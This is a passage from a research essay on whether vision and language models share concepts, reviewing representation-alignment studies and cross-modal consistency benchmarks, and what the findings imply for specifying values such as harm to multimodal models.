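Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger networks can also look more alike simply because of their size. The 0.66 correlation held after correcting for this. But alignment did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematical word problems, so it may reflect knowledge of the world more than general ability.

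Some of the strongest evidence for shared structure comes from matching images with text without any paired examples, which would not be possible if image and text representations had little in common. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model with 109 million parameters to give similar vectors to different descriptions of the same scene. They then matched its vector space to a vision model's using only the shape of each space. For 64 percent of images, the correct category was among the top five matches out of 100, compared with 5 percent by chance.

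The small text model also aligned better with vision than Qwen2.5-72B did, scoring 0.184 against 0.154 on the Wikipedia pictures. Training data may therefore matter more than model size. But the small model's training grouped descriptions by scene, which gave it some indirect information about images, so its training was less independent of vision than an ordinary language model's.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove that, in an idealised world, this kind of training leads every modality to the same arrangement, apart from a rotation. The proof needs training pairs that connect different states of the world. If both members of every pair show exactly the same state, any well-spread arrangement satisfies the training objective, so two models need not learn the same one. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, a reply from November 2026, raises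 this objection.

### Broad agreement and fine detail

Two models can represent the same broad categories but differ in all finer detail. In a small set of pictures, both models may match a photograph of a car to the only other car. In a larger set, the vision model may match it to a car at the same angle, while the language model matches its caption to one that names the same make. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of items to search from 1,024 to 15 million, alignment for the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Alignment stayed stable when they compared the nearest 1 percent of items instead, so that the neighbourhood grew with the collection. The models apparently share a coarse arrangement of items but not a fine one. Herbst and colleagues reported a more positive result, but they used sets of 1,024 pictures, so it does not show that fine-grained alignment holds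 in larger collections.

Herbst and colleagues found much weaker alignment between models of different modalities than between models of the same modality. On the Wikipedia pictures, alignment between DINOv3 and the language model Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.143. Alignment reached 0.538 between two vision models and about 0.5 between two language models. Better captions raised the scores between modalities to just over 0.3.

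Part of this gap may come from the captions. One person might describe a photograph as "a dog on a beach" and another as "a wet spaniel chasing a ball". A language model gives these captions different vectors, which lowers its measured alignment with the photograph. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, used several captions per scene to separate this noise from real disagreement:

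measured CKA = corrected CKA × reliability of images × reliability of captions

A caption reliability of 1 would mean that a model gives every caption of a scene the same vector. The table compares each language model with a large version of the vision model DINOv2 on 3,200 photographs. Each scene has only one photograph, so the image reliability is 1.

| Language model | Measured CKA | Caption reliability | Corrected CKA |
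|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 (22 million parameters) | 0.517 | 0.796 | 0.650 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.438 | 0.669 | 0.655 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 |

MiniLM-L6's large apparent lead comes mainly from its lower sensitivity to wording, and it disappears after the correction. In the Pythia family, corrected scores rise slightly with model size, whereas uncorrected scores fall. This rise is weak support for convergence because the corrected Pythia scores hardly change with size on video clips.

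Noise can also make models of the same modality look too similar, because two language models that read the same caption both respond to its particular wording. In Kutlu's tests, their median CKA was 0.574 when they read the same caption and 0.193 when they read different captions of the same photograph. Comparisons like those of Herbst and colleagues may therefore exaggerate the gap between modalities.

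After the correction, Pythia-6.9B matched DINOv2 on photographs almost as well (0.672) as the closest vision model from another family (0.679). On video, a clear gap remained (0.546 and 0.684). The video result is more reliable because the method passed a preset test of its precision on video but failed it on photographs. The correction discounts details that only one caption mentions, so a high corrected score is compatible with the lack of fine agreement that Koepke and colleagues found.

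### Can a simple map connect images and text?

The learned projection in many adapter models is a linear map, which can rotate, stretch or flatten a space but not bend it. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, worked out when such a map can take every concept's image vector v to its text vector w. It exists exactly when, for every choice of the numbers a:

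if a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … = 0, then a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … = 0

Suppose the image vector for "zebra" is the sum of those for "horse" and "stripes". The text vectors must then add up in the same way, or the map would have to send the zebra to two places at once. One way to guarantee this is for every pair of concepts to have the same similarity in both modalities. Gideoni and colleagues tested for that with captioned photographs:

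difference = √ mean[(similarity of two images − similarity of their captions)²]

They compared the result with the difference between two text models, which they set to 1.

| Models compared | Relative difference |
|---|---|
| Two text models | 1.0 |
| Two vision models | 1.3 |
| A vision model and a text model | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image and text networks | 2.9 |

The similarities differed about three times more across modalities than within them. In one example, the captions of two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of 0.97, but the photographs had a similarity of −0.06.

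Gideoni and colleagues also tested analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman". If a model's vectors follow this analogy, queen − king + man should be close to woman. To get a vision model's vector for each of 746 words, they averaged its vectors for 5 to 10 pictures of that word. They then tried 15,455 analogies. The right answer was among the ten nearest words more than 75 percent of the time in every text model, but less than 45 percent of the time in every vision model. Many of the analogies depend on relations that are hard to photograph, such as the one between a country and its capital, so the test partly measures what pictures can show.

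These results do not quite prove that no linear map exists, because differences in how similar concepts are within each space rule out only a map that preserves distances. If a space has more dimensions than there are concepts to match, a linear map can usually connect them all, even between unrelated spaces. Such a map might not work for a concept missing from its training.

Gideoni and colleagues therefore trained adapter models on captioned images from which they had removed everything they could find about certain things, such as zebras, pizzas and umbrellas. The vision networks had already learned to classify these things, and the language models could still answer written questions about them. The table shows how often the combined models recognised them in pictures.

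| Model | Without the captioned examples | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Small captioning model | 1.2% | 84.0% |
| Small model that matches images with text | 3.8% | 81.0% |
| Version of LLaVA-1.5-7B | 21.5% | 87.3% |

More complex adapters did not help the small models much. The larger model did better, but possibly because the filter had missed some examples. Stricter filtering roughly halved its accuracy. In an earlier run, the filter missed about 20 captions containing "tooth brush" as two words, and the model recognised toothbrushes much more often. A link between a picture and a word therefore seems easy to learn, but the model needs some examples.

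The errors suggest that the map could transfer broad properties it had learned from other things, such as stripes and roundness, but could not pick out the right concept. LLaVA described one zebra as a "black and white striped giraffe" and one pizza as a large, round pie with a crust. We would expect this if the two spaces had separate concepts but a similar coarse arrangement.

### Do images and captions just carry different information?

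Gideoni and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the data. The caption "green" leaves out the exact shade in a picture, and no adapter can recover it. They expect the mismatch to persist in models of any size and conclude that a strong version of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is false.

Huh and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that words may never fully convey a total solar eclipse and that a picture cannot easily express a belief in freedom of speech. They suggest that representations will align only as far as the two inputs contain the same information, and they found that more detailed captions improved alignment. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different models arrange things in similar ways but rejects the idea that they are approaching some deeper reality.

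This reply weakens the hypothesis, but it also weakens the case that low alignment means separate concepts. The vector for a photograph represents the whole scene, including the angle and lighting, so two photographs of dogs can have vectors that are far apart even if the model uses the same concept of a dog for both.

But the models failed with zebras because they lacked a link between their two networks, not because they lacked information. In the small models, both networks stayed frozen, so adding captioned zebras to the training changed only the connection between them. This raised accuracy for the whole group of things from about 1 percent to over 80 percent.

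### What joint training adds

Separately trained networks are a hard case for unified concepts, since a shared concept might form only when one network learns from both modalities. *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It* (Qin, Varghese and colleagues, 2025) compared seven language models with versions further trained on images and text. Both versions read written descriptions of scenes and answered questions that required knowledge of categories. For example, if a description mentioned a dog, the question might be whether the scene contained any mammals. To get credit, a model also had to reject four wrong categories.

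In six of the seven pairs, the version trained with images did better, though the test contained no pictures. But in most pairs, the two versions did about equally well when asked directly whether, for example, a cat is an animal. The arrangement of words in their output layers was also nearly the same, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.99. Qin and colleagues conclude that training with images improved how the models used their knowledge of categories more than it changed the knowledge itself.

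Some evidence suggests that visual information was involved. The image-trained version of Qwen2.5 was more accurate on categories whose members look alike, and this pattern was much weaker in the text-only version. This is only a correlation, and extra practice at answering questions about scenes may also have helped.

The stable word vectors are only weak evidence that visual and verbal concepts stayed separate. A model could connect both modalities in its middle layers and leave its output layer almost unchanged. These models had also already learned category membership well from text, so images had little to add. A better test would use facts that text rarely mentions, such as the shape of an animal's ears.

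Training a model on both images and text does not guarantee closer alignment between them. Herbst and colleagues found that some pairs of separately trained models were more closely aligned than CLIP's image and text encoders, although Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, another jointly trained model, was more closely aligned than CLIP or those pairs. CLIP's training does not directly reward making the relations among photographs resemble the relations among captions.

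### Similar arrangements and single concepts

A vision model and a language model could be perfectly aligned without sharing a concept, because altering one would not affect the other, just as drawing a road on one copy of a map does not add it to another copy. A single multimodal model could also have matching representations in two components, each with its own concept of a dog. He and colleagues likewise note of their own results that similar representations do not prove shared processing.

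Convergence would still make links easier to form. In their idealised setting, Balestriero and LeCun prove that as many matched pairs as the space has dimensions are enough to find the rotation between two modalities, and that the same rotation then aligns everything else. A model whose visual and verbal spaces had converged this far could name a zebra without ever having seen a captioned picture of one.

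Larger models may move toward shared concepts, but the evidence so far is limited to broad categories. Even a model that passed the zebra test might keep two separate concepts of a zebra, each with its own details, and changing one might not change the other.

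## What each answer means for specifying values

Developers tell a model what to aim for largely in language. They write principles, work through example cases and rate the model's answers, so that training makes the better answers more likely. OpenAI publishes its principles as the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values, including minimising harm. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

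According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. But a model can foresee a consequence without recognising it as harmful, so how it applies the rule depends on whatever it uses as its concept of harm.

Examples can clarify the intended concept only if they distinguish it from the alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations all support the same answer. If every harmful act in a set of examples is also illegal, a model could learn to avoid illegal acts rather than harmful ones and still get every example right.

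### Why concepts come before values

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, argue that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. In one of their examples, an image classifier learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the animals. If its developers had told it to keep people away from wolves, it would have kept them away from snow. In another, a child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, so she and her father may disagree about whether their shares are equal even though both want them to be.

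The concepts don't have to match exactly. Rane and colleagues point out that two people can talk about apples even if one thinks of a sweet red apple and the other of a sour green one. For a value, it is probably enough that the concepts agree about the cases the value is supposed to cover. There is some evidence of differences even within text. Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, found that the nearest neighbours of some value words in language models differ from the words that people consider closest.

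Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, had earlier put the argument in mathematical form. They used *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a program watches someone act and works out which rewards would explain the behaviour:

P(R | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R) · P(R)

Here R is the person's rewards and ζ is the path they took. To calculate how likely a path is, the program also has to assume something about how the person thinks the world works. Standard methods assume that the person plans with an accurate picture of it, T. Rane and colleagues let the program infer the person's own simplified picture, T̃, at the same time as the rewards:

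P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) · P(R, T̃)

In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the only way to the bakery is through an unlocked building that she believes is locked. Suppose she makes three trips. On the first, the bakery is on an open street and she goes there. On the other two, it is behind the building and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose also that people who think they can reach both places choose the one they prefer 90 percent of the time. The table shows how likely her three choices are in each case.

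| What Alice believes | She prefers the bakery | She prefers the restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| The building is open | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| The building is locked | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

The same behaviour can lead a program to opposite conclusions about what Alice values, depending on which rows it considers. If it considers only the first row, the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.009 ÷ 0.09, or 10 percent. If it treats both rows as equally likely at the start, the probability is 0.909 ÷ 1.09, or 83 percent.

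Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward a program could lose by ignoring the difference:

loss ≤ [γ · R_max ÷ (1 − γ)²] · max‖T − T̃‖

R_max is the largest possible reward, γ is how much future rewards count compared with present ones, and the last term is the largest difference between the true and imagined chances of an action's outcomes. The first term is 90 times R_max when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 times R_max when γ is 0.99. A small mismatch can therefore cause a large loss when future rewards count heavily, although the formula gives only the worst case.

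In simulated mazes built like Alice's city, the standard program was confidently wrong in the hard case, while the program that also inferred beliefs was right. Of 100 people who watched the same paths, 70 percent identified the preferred goal in the hard case, and at least 98 percent did in each of the other three.

The maze example is very different from a language model learning about harm. The program chose between only two pictures of each maze, and Alice arguably lacks a fact about a building rather than a concept. But training a model on people's ratings of its answers raises a similar problem. If someone approves a model's advice about a photograph of a kitchen because she hasn't noticed that a pan is on fire, training rewards the model for ignoring the fire. A multimodal model may also have two concepts of harm to align with ours, one for words and one for pictures.

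### How far a lesson in text would reach

If a model has a unified concept of harm, learning from text to avoid harm should also lead it to avoid harm when it works with images, provided it recognizes what they show. Mistakes should carry over too. If the written examples teach the model that only physical injury counts as harm, it will overlook a photograph of classmates humiliating a child, just as it would overlook a description of the scene. Developers could find this mistake by testing in text, and correcting it there should correct it for images too.

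With linked concepts, the value attaches to the textual concept and reaches images only as well as the link does. If the model has learned nothing about harm from images directly, then roughly:

success on images = success on text × reliability of the link

If a model recognises 95 percent of harmful situations in writing, and its link between text and image concepts works for 80 percent of photographs, it would recognise 76 percent of harmful situations in photographs. The link is unlikely to be equally good for every kind of harm. Captions often mention blood and weapons, but a photograph of an elderly man signing a document rarely comes with a caption explaining that his nephew is cheating him. A weak link might also stop some of the model's mistakes about text from carrying over to images, but developers could not rely on that.

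Harm may transfer between text and images better than most concepts, because it presumably appears very often in both kinds of training data. Happiness and sadness, which are presumably also common in both, could be steered across the two. But a value can also fail to transfer because the model has tied it to particular wording, as happened with some edited facts.

### Whether text can specify suffering

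A strict grounded theory raises a more basic problem. If a concept of suffering consists partly of what it is like to suffer, a model trained only on text may learn how people use the word without getting the whole concept. Rane and colleagues (2024) describe words as placeholders that gradually gain meaning through experience. They also use the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's argument about a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean "rabbit", "part of a rabbit" or "stage in the life of a rabbit", and the speaker's behaviour fits all three.

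Adding images would not solve either problem. Quine's linguist can see the rabbit and still can't be certain what the word means. A photograph of someone in pain shows how pain looks from outside, so a model trained on millions of them would learn more about faces but not how pain feels. Barsalou includes introspection among the experiences that concepts come from, and it has no clear equivalent in a collection of captioned photographs.

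An amodal theorist can reply that a model can follow a rule against causing suffering without having the whole concept. The model needs information about what makes people suffer, how to tell when they are suffering, what relieves it and how bad they consider it, and people have written about all of this at length. A doctor who has never had a kidney stone can still treat one and take the patient's pain seriously. Similarly, people born blind know a good deal about colours. Chalmers's point about language also implies that the model's word "suffering" can refer to suffering even if the model has only part of the concept.

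The reply seems right for familiar cases, where people have already described what hurts and how much, but it is less convincing for unfamiliar ones. A model might infer how much an unusual experience hurts from the kind of experience it is, much as blind people inferred how animals look. That inference might be wrong, with no sign that it was a guess.

### The same dilemmas as text, captions and images

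In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (March 2026), Yang, Xu and colleagues directly tested whether models make the same moral choices in different modalities. They generated 84,240 versions of 23 dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. Each version had a written description and a picture in the style of a simple video game, with the same description printed in it.

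Six models answered yes or no to each dilemma in three conditions. In the text condition they received the description, and in the image condition they received only the picture. In the caption condition, each model first described the picture and copied out the words in it, then answered from what it had written. The models were LLaVA-v1.6-34B, two sizes of Qwen3-VL, LLaMA-3.2-90B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which is a current frontier model.

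One set of 2,105 versions varied only the number of lives at stake, from ten lost for each one saved to ten saved for each one lost. With text, LLaMA chose to act about 10 percent of the time at the first extreme and 60 percent at the second. With images, it chose to act between 30 and 35 percent of the time at every ratio. Most of the other models were also less sensitive to the ratio with images than with text. The ratio had little effect on LLaVA in any condition, but LLaVA almost never acted with text and almost always acted with images. Gemini was as sensitive with images as with text, and the larger Qwen model was more consistent than the smaller one.

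Other considerations changed too. The table shows how two of them affected the odds that a model would act, calculated from the effects Yang and colleagues report.

| Consideration | Text | Captions | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting uses harm to one person as a means of saving others (LLaMA) | −34% | −21% | +6% |
| Acting benefits the one who decides (LLaVA) | −16% | −5% | +58% |

Yang and colleagues also compared five kinds of moral concern, which psychologists call *moral foundations*: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. With text, most models gave some weight to all five. GPT-4o-mini and the smaller Qwen model favoured care and loyalty more when they worked from captions. LLaVA also shifted towards care and loyalty, mainly with images, and gave almost no weight to authority and purity. LLaMA's preferences all became weaker with images.

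Some changes were for the better. With text, the models preferred saving women over men and poor people over rich people, but with images these preferences nearly disappeared. Text is a convenient baseline, but a model's answers to written dilemmas are not always the ones its developers should want.

### How much of the change is misperception

The caption results suggest that the models did not simply misread the pictures. If they had, their captions and copies should also have been wrong, and their answers should have been as insensitive to the numbers in the caption condition as in the image condition. But most models responded to the number of lives in captions much as they did in text. Their copies of the printed descriptions were also 95 to 99.9 percent accurate for these dilemmas. That score counts characters, so one wrong digit would hardly lower it, but the models still responded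 to the numbers when working from their own copies.

Misreading therefore probably explains little of the flattened response. It could explain more on a separate set of trolley problems, where GPT-4o-mini's copies scored only 67 percent, partly because refusals counted as failures.

The shifts in moral concerns are partly due to the captions, which add a lot of detail. When harm was a means of saving others, a little over a third of LLaMA's total shift (in log odds) was already present with captions. For LLaVA's shift on personal benefit, the share was about a fifth. The rest appeared only when the models answered directly from the picture.

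Yang and colleagues conclude that images trigger something like the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists describe in people. They also suggest what seems a simpler explanation, that safety training has mostly used text. But the captions also helped by putting the scene into words before the models had to decide, whereas with images the models had to answer yes or no at once. BAGEL did far better at simple drawing problems when it reasoned in writing first, so part of the difference between captions and images may come from the chance to write.

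The result fits separate but linked concepts, where the value depends on the text concept. It also fits a single shared concept that these models reach from a picture only after some extra processing. Researchers could learn more by showing the printed description without the drawing, to test whether the drawing distracts the models or whether reading words from pixels is enough to cause the change. They could also let the models reason in writing while looking at the picture.

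### When an image should change the verdict

Yang and colleagues designed each picture to show the same situation as its description, so a change in the answer was probably a mistake. In everyday use, a picture often adds relevant information. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who feels overheated and accepts an opened bottle of water from an older stranger. This sounds risky in writing, but the picture shows a visibly overheated person, a concerned older adult and a public place in daylight, and people who saw it rated the action as neutral.

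MM-SCALE has 8,444 pictures and 21,977 written actions, with several actions for nearly every picture. Three people rated how acceptable each action was from 1 to 5 and reported whether they relied on the text, the picture or both. The picture mattered for 82 percent of the actions.

Park and colleagues then tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7, on pairs of actions that shared a picture and had average ratings at least one point apart. The models put the more acceptable action first in 53 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A single rater agreed with the other two 72 percent of the time, so the task is hard for people too, but the models were clearly worse. They did worst when one rating depended on the picture alone and the other on picture and text together.

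The models also explained their ratings, and another model judged what each explanation depended on. Where people had relied on the picture, 54 to 79 percent of the explanations did not depend on it, even though many described it. Even when an explanation seemed to depend on the picture, replacing the picture with a grey patch often left the rating unchanged. People agreed with the judging model only 71.5 percent of the time. The human ratings came from English speakers in the US and UK, and other people might weigh the pictures differently.

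Pictures changed models' answers too little in MM-SCALE and too much in the trolley problems, possibly because of where the models found the relevant words. In MM-SCALE, the action was in typed text, so a model could rate it without using the picture. In the trolley problems, everything was in the picture. Models in both studies seem to have judged best when they could work from typed text.

A developer should therefore require a model's verdict to change when a picture adds or removes a morally relevant fact, and to stay the same when it doesn't. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* that drawing a tick or a cross on a photograph, which changes no morally relevant fact, reversed about one verdict in eight across 23 models.

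### What developers should do

If concepts are unified, developers should put most of their effort into the text, because a mistake there will spread to every modality. They need examples that distinguish between possible meanings of harm, such as a legal act that ruins someone or an illegal one that hurts nobody. They would still need to test with images, mainly to check that the model correctly identifies what they show.

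If concepts are linked, developers should teach each value in every modality the model uses, and concentrate on harms that captions seldom mention. They could also strengthen the link itself. Condez, Tavares and Magalhães (2025), in *MoralCLIP*, did this for CLIP using 15,000 captioned images with labels for the five moral foundations. They trained the model so that the similarity of an image and a text also reflected how many labels the two shared:

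target similarity = 2 · (labels in common ÷ labels in either) − 1

A photograph labelled for care and a sentence labelled for care and loyalty share only one of two labels, so their target is 0. If their labels were identical, the target would be 1, even if the photograph showed a nurse and the sentence described someone feeding a stray cat. Training on these targets could connect different examples of care, but a classifier supplied most of the labels, so the model would also learn the classifier's mistakes.

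It would be easier to have the model describe a picture before judging it. The caption results suggest this would restore much of the sensitivity to the number of lives. But the description has to include every detail that matters to the judgment. A model that leaves out the older stranger's look of concern may still misjudge the bottle of water.

If a strict grounded theory is right, neither more text nor more pictures will fully specify suffering. Developers could still teach the model which familiar experiences people find painful, and how painful. For unfamiliar experiences, they should ask the people affected rather than rely on the model's inference.

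Developers can find out which approach a particular model needs by teaching it an invented rule in text, such as that nobody may carry a lantern through a red door. They can then test it on newly worded descriptions of people breaking the rule and on text-free pictures of the same thing. If the model applies the rule to the descriptions and can identify the lantern and the door in the pictures, but does not object to the violation there, it needs to learn such rules from pictures too. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the model can apply rules about harm to pictures, because fraud and neglect are much harder to recognise in a photograph than lanterns and red doors.

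## What each answer means for consistent behaviour

A model has *cross-modal consistency* if it gives the same answer to the same content whether it arrives as text, a picture or a recording. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs across Text and Audio Modalities for Accessible Disaster Assistance* (2026) reports that two models that process sound gave a detailed, useful answer to a typed emergency query, but only a generic one when the same query was spoken.

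Consistency is different from accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 yes/no questions twice, once as text and once as pictures, and gets 80 right each time. If it gets the same 20 wrong both times, its answers agree on all 100. If its mistakes fall on different questions, they agree on only 60. If the mistakes are unrelated, we should expect agreement on 68:

agreement = (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68

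Unequal accuracy shows that a model is inconsistent, but equal accuracy does not show that it is consistent. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right as text and 70 right when the same questions are given as pictures must have answered at least 20 of them differently.

### The same question as text and as a picture of text

In *Same Content, Different Answers*, van Sprang, Samson and colleagues (2025) measured consistency directly by testing 15 models on a benchmark called REST. Each question came as typed text, as a picture of that text, and as a mixture of the two. The questions came from three existing tests of knowledge and mathematics, plus 150 new sets of equations that no model could have seen in training. A model's score is the share of questions on which it gave the same answer in all three forms.

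A second benchmark, REST+, compares the typed version of 1,085 exam questions with ten pictures of each, which vary in font, resolution and colour. Scores tend to be lower, partly because a model's answers have to agree across more versions.

| Model | REST | REST+ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| InternVL3-14B | 78.4% | 72.1% |
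| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 6.6% | 5.8% |

Much of this inconsistency doesn't show up in accuracy scores alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite solved 43 percent of the equations as text, 49 percent as pictures and 35 percent as a mixture of the two. It solved 73 percent in at least one form, but gave the same answer in all three forms for only 13 percent.

Misread characters do not explain most of the inconsistency. The models also transcribed each picture, and the scores above count only questions where they got every letter and digit right. No model's REST score fell by more than 1.6 points when the other questions were included. However, the transcription was a separate request, so a model may still have misread a picture while solving the problem.

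Some of the inconsistency may also have nothing to do with modality. A model can give different answers to the same typed question if it runs twice or if someone rewords the question. The researchers turned off random variation where they could, but GPT-5-mini did not allow this. A fairer measure would subtract a baseline:

effect of modality = disagreement between text and pictures − disagreement between two typed versions

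Low resolution made some models less consistent mainly by making the text harder to read. Claude Haiku 4.5 was consistent on 54 percent of all questions at the lowest resolution and 76 percent at the highest. Among questions it could transcribe, the difference disappeared (79 and 77 percent). GPT-5-mini's consistency still fell from 84 to 75 percent on questions it could transcribe.

Fonts made little difference, but every model was more accurate with at least one colour than with black text. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, for example, scored 87 percent with red text and 82 percent with black. Chance could explain this result, because each colour appeared on only about 180 questions, and the best of six colours will often beat black by luck.

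In the open models, consistency correlated with how similar the vectors for photographs were to the vectors for their labels. We would expect this if shared concepts make behaviour consistent, but van Sprang and colleagues did not test for causation, and better models may do well on both. Similar vectors can also be misleading. *Omni-Modal LLMs Know More Than They Say* (2026) reports that adding random, irrelevant text can reduce the measured distance between modalities.

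### Pictures of things

REST mostly tests whether models can reason about words they read from a picture, so it does not show whether a picture of a dog leads to the same concept as the word "dog". *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. It replaces words in 1,516 exam questions with pictures of the things those words name, an average of 4.6 per question. It tests 42 models, including versions of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1.

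Every model became less accurate, by an average of 19.6 percentage points. The losses ranged from 4.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. To find the cause, the researchers also replaced the words with pictures of the written words.

| Model | Typed words | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4% | 97.6% | 92.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0% | 97.6% | 90.3% |
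| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.5% | 91.7% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5% | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3% | 87.3% | 68.5% |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0% | 31.5% | 30.1% |

For most models, the loss in accuracy came mainly from pictures of things, but LLaVA-OV-7B lost almost as much with pictures of words. Adding blank pictures to the typed questions changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input did not cause the loss.

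Ambiguous pictures could account for part of the loss. Two people who chose what a picture showed from four options were right about 90 percent of the time. At that rate, they would identify all the pictures in a typical question only about 60 percent of the time. The researchers tried to prevent this by keeping only questions that another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, could answer after replacing the pictures with its own captions. When GPT-5-mini did most of the filtering instead, Gemini 3 Flash's loss rose from 4.2 to 7.7 points, though the ranking of the nine retested models stayed the same.

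Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average, compared with 25.5 for the others. Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step was less reliable, widening the gap for one version of Qwen3-VL and narrowing it for another. Ten times as much training computation reduced the loss by only about 2.8 points. All these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026, whose losses may be smaller.

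### Adding sound

*XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to sound. The benchmark has 10,220 items. A barking dog, for example, can appear as a picture, a recording or the words "dog barking". A model receives the item in one modality and chooses the match from four options in another. The three modalities give six combinations of question and answer modality, for a total of 61,320 questions.

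| Item → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Image or video → text | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text → image or video | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Sound → text | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → sound | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Image or video → sound | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Sound → image or video | 58.9% | 91.5% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, averaged 70.6 percent, and people averaged 91.5 percent. In one case, the model matched a recording of a didgeridoo to the right name but matched the same recording to the wrong picture.

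A missing link between sound and image could explain that error, but a model with a single shared concept could make it too. If the model had to turn a sound into words and then match the words to a picture, we might expect an accuracy of about 0.71 × 0.80, or 57 percent, which is close to the actual 59 percent. A model with a single concept of a didgeridoo would also have to recognise both the recording and the picture, and its mistakes could multiply in the same way.

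Cho and Park (2026), in *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models*, gave models XModBench questions with the evidence as either a sound or an image, and counted how often the two answers to the same question differed. On 1,350 questions that needed outside knowledge, the answers differed 23 percent of the time for Qwen2.5-Omni, 36 percent for MiniCPM-o 4.5 and 61 percent for a small version of Gemma 4. On 465 spatial questions, they differed 54 to 70 percent of the time.

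They also found three directions from which a probe could read the model's chosen answer. When the model answered differently for the sound and the image, its states for the two were further apart along these directions. In cases where the answers had matched, pushing the state for only one modality created a disagreement 77 to 100 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 25 percent when both were pushed the same way. The pushes had to be very large. The experiment also shows where a disagreement appears but doesn't explain its cause, since a misheard sound would also lead to a different answer state.

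### Three causes of inconsistency

Suppose a model reads that a dog has eaten a bar of dark chocolate and recommends calling a vet, but says the dog is fine when shown a photograph of the same event. It may have mistaken the chocolate for a piece of wood. It may have recognised the chocolate but reasoned less well from a picture than from text. Or it may have a visual concept of chocolate that is separate from the one it uses in text and does not include the fact that chocolate is poisonous to dogs.

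| Cause | Can the model say what the picture shows? | Where it makes mistakes | What should help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | No | Unclear or unfamiliar pictures | A clearer picture, or a correct description |
| Weaker reasoning | Yes | Questions with several steps, on any subject | More steps of reasoning |
| Different concepts | Yes | Particular things or facts, even in one-step questions | Teaching the fact in the other modality |

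Asking the model to describe the picture shows whether it misperceived the picture, but does not separate the other two causes. If the model answers better after writing a description first, that does not separate them either, because the words could help it reason or could activate a separate textual concept.

Researchers can test whether a model's failures come from separate concepts or weaker reasoning by teaching it a new fact in text, then asking about that fact using pictures of things it can name. They can compare its answers with its answers to equally short questions about facts it already knew from both text and pictures. Weaker reasoning should affect both sets about equally. If the model can use the new fact in newly worded text but fails mainly on that fact in the picture test, separate concepts become a more likely explanation.

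None of these benchmarks includes that comparison. The equations in REST involve only letters, digits and simple arithmetic, so inconsistency there probably comes from weaker reasoning or random variation. The losses in TokenSwap come mostly from misperception or a weak link between the picture and the concept. The gains from back-patching suggest models also process some images too slowly. Moral verdicts that change between text and images could have any of the three causes.

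### Does safety training carry over?

Developers train models to refuse some requests, and much of that training uses text. Aerni and colleagues found that text-only training to refuse unsafe requests did not reliably carry over to a model's image generation.

If the concepts are separate but linked, training a model in text may not change what it draws, because what it learns in text affects images only through the link. If drawing depends on a separate visual concept, the model may produce a picture without using anything the training changed.

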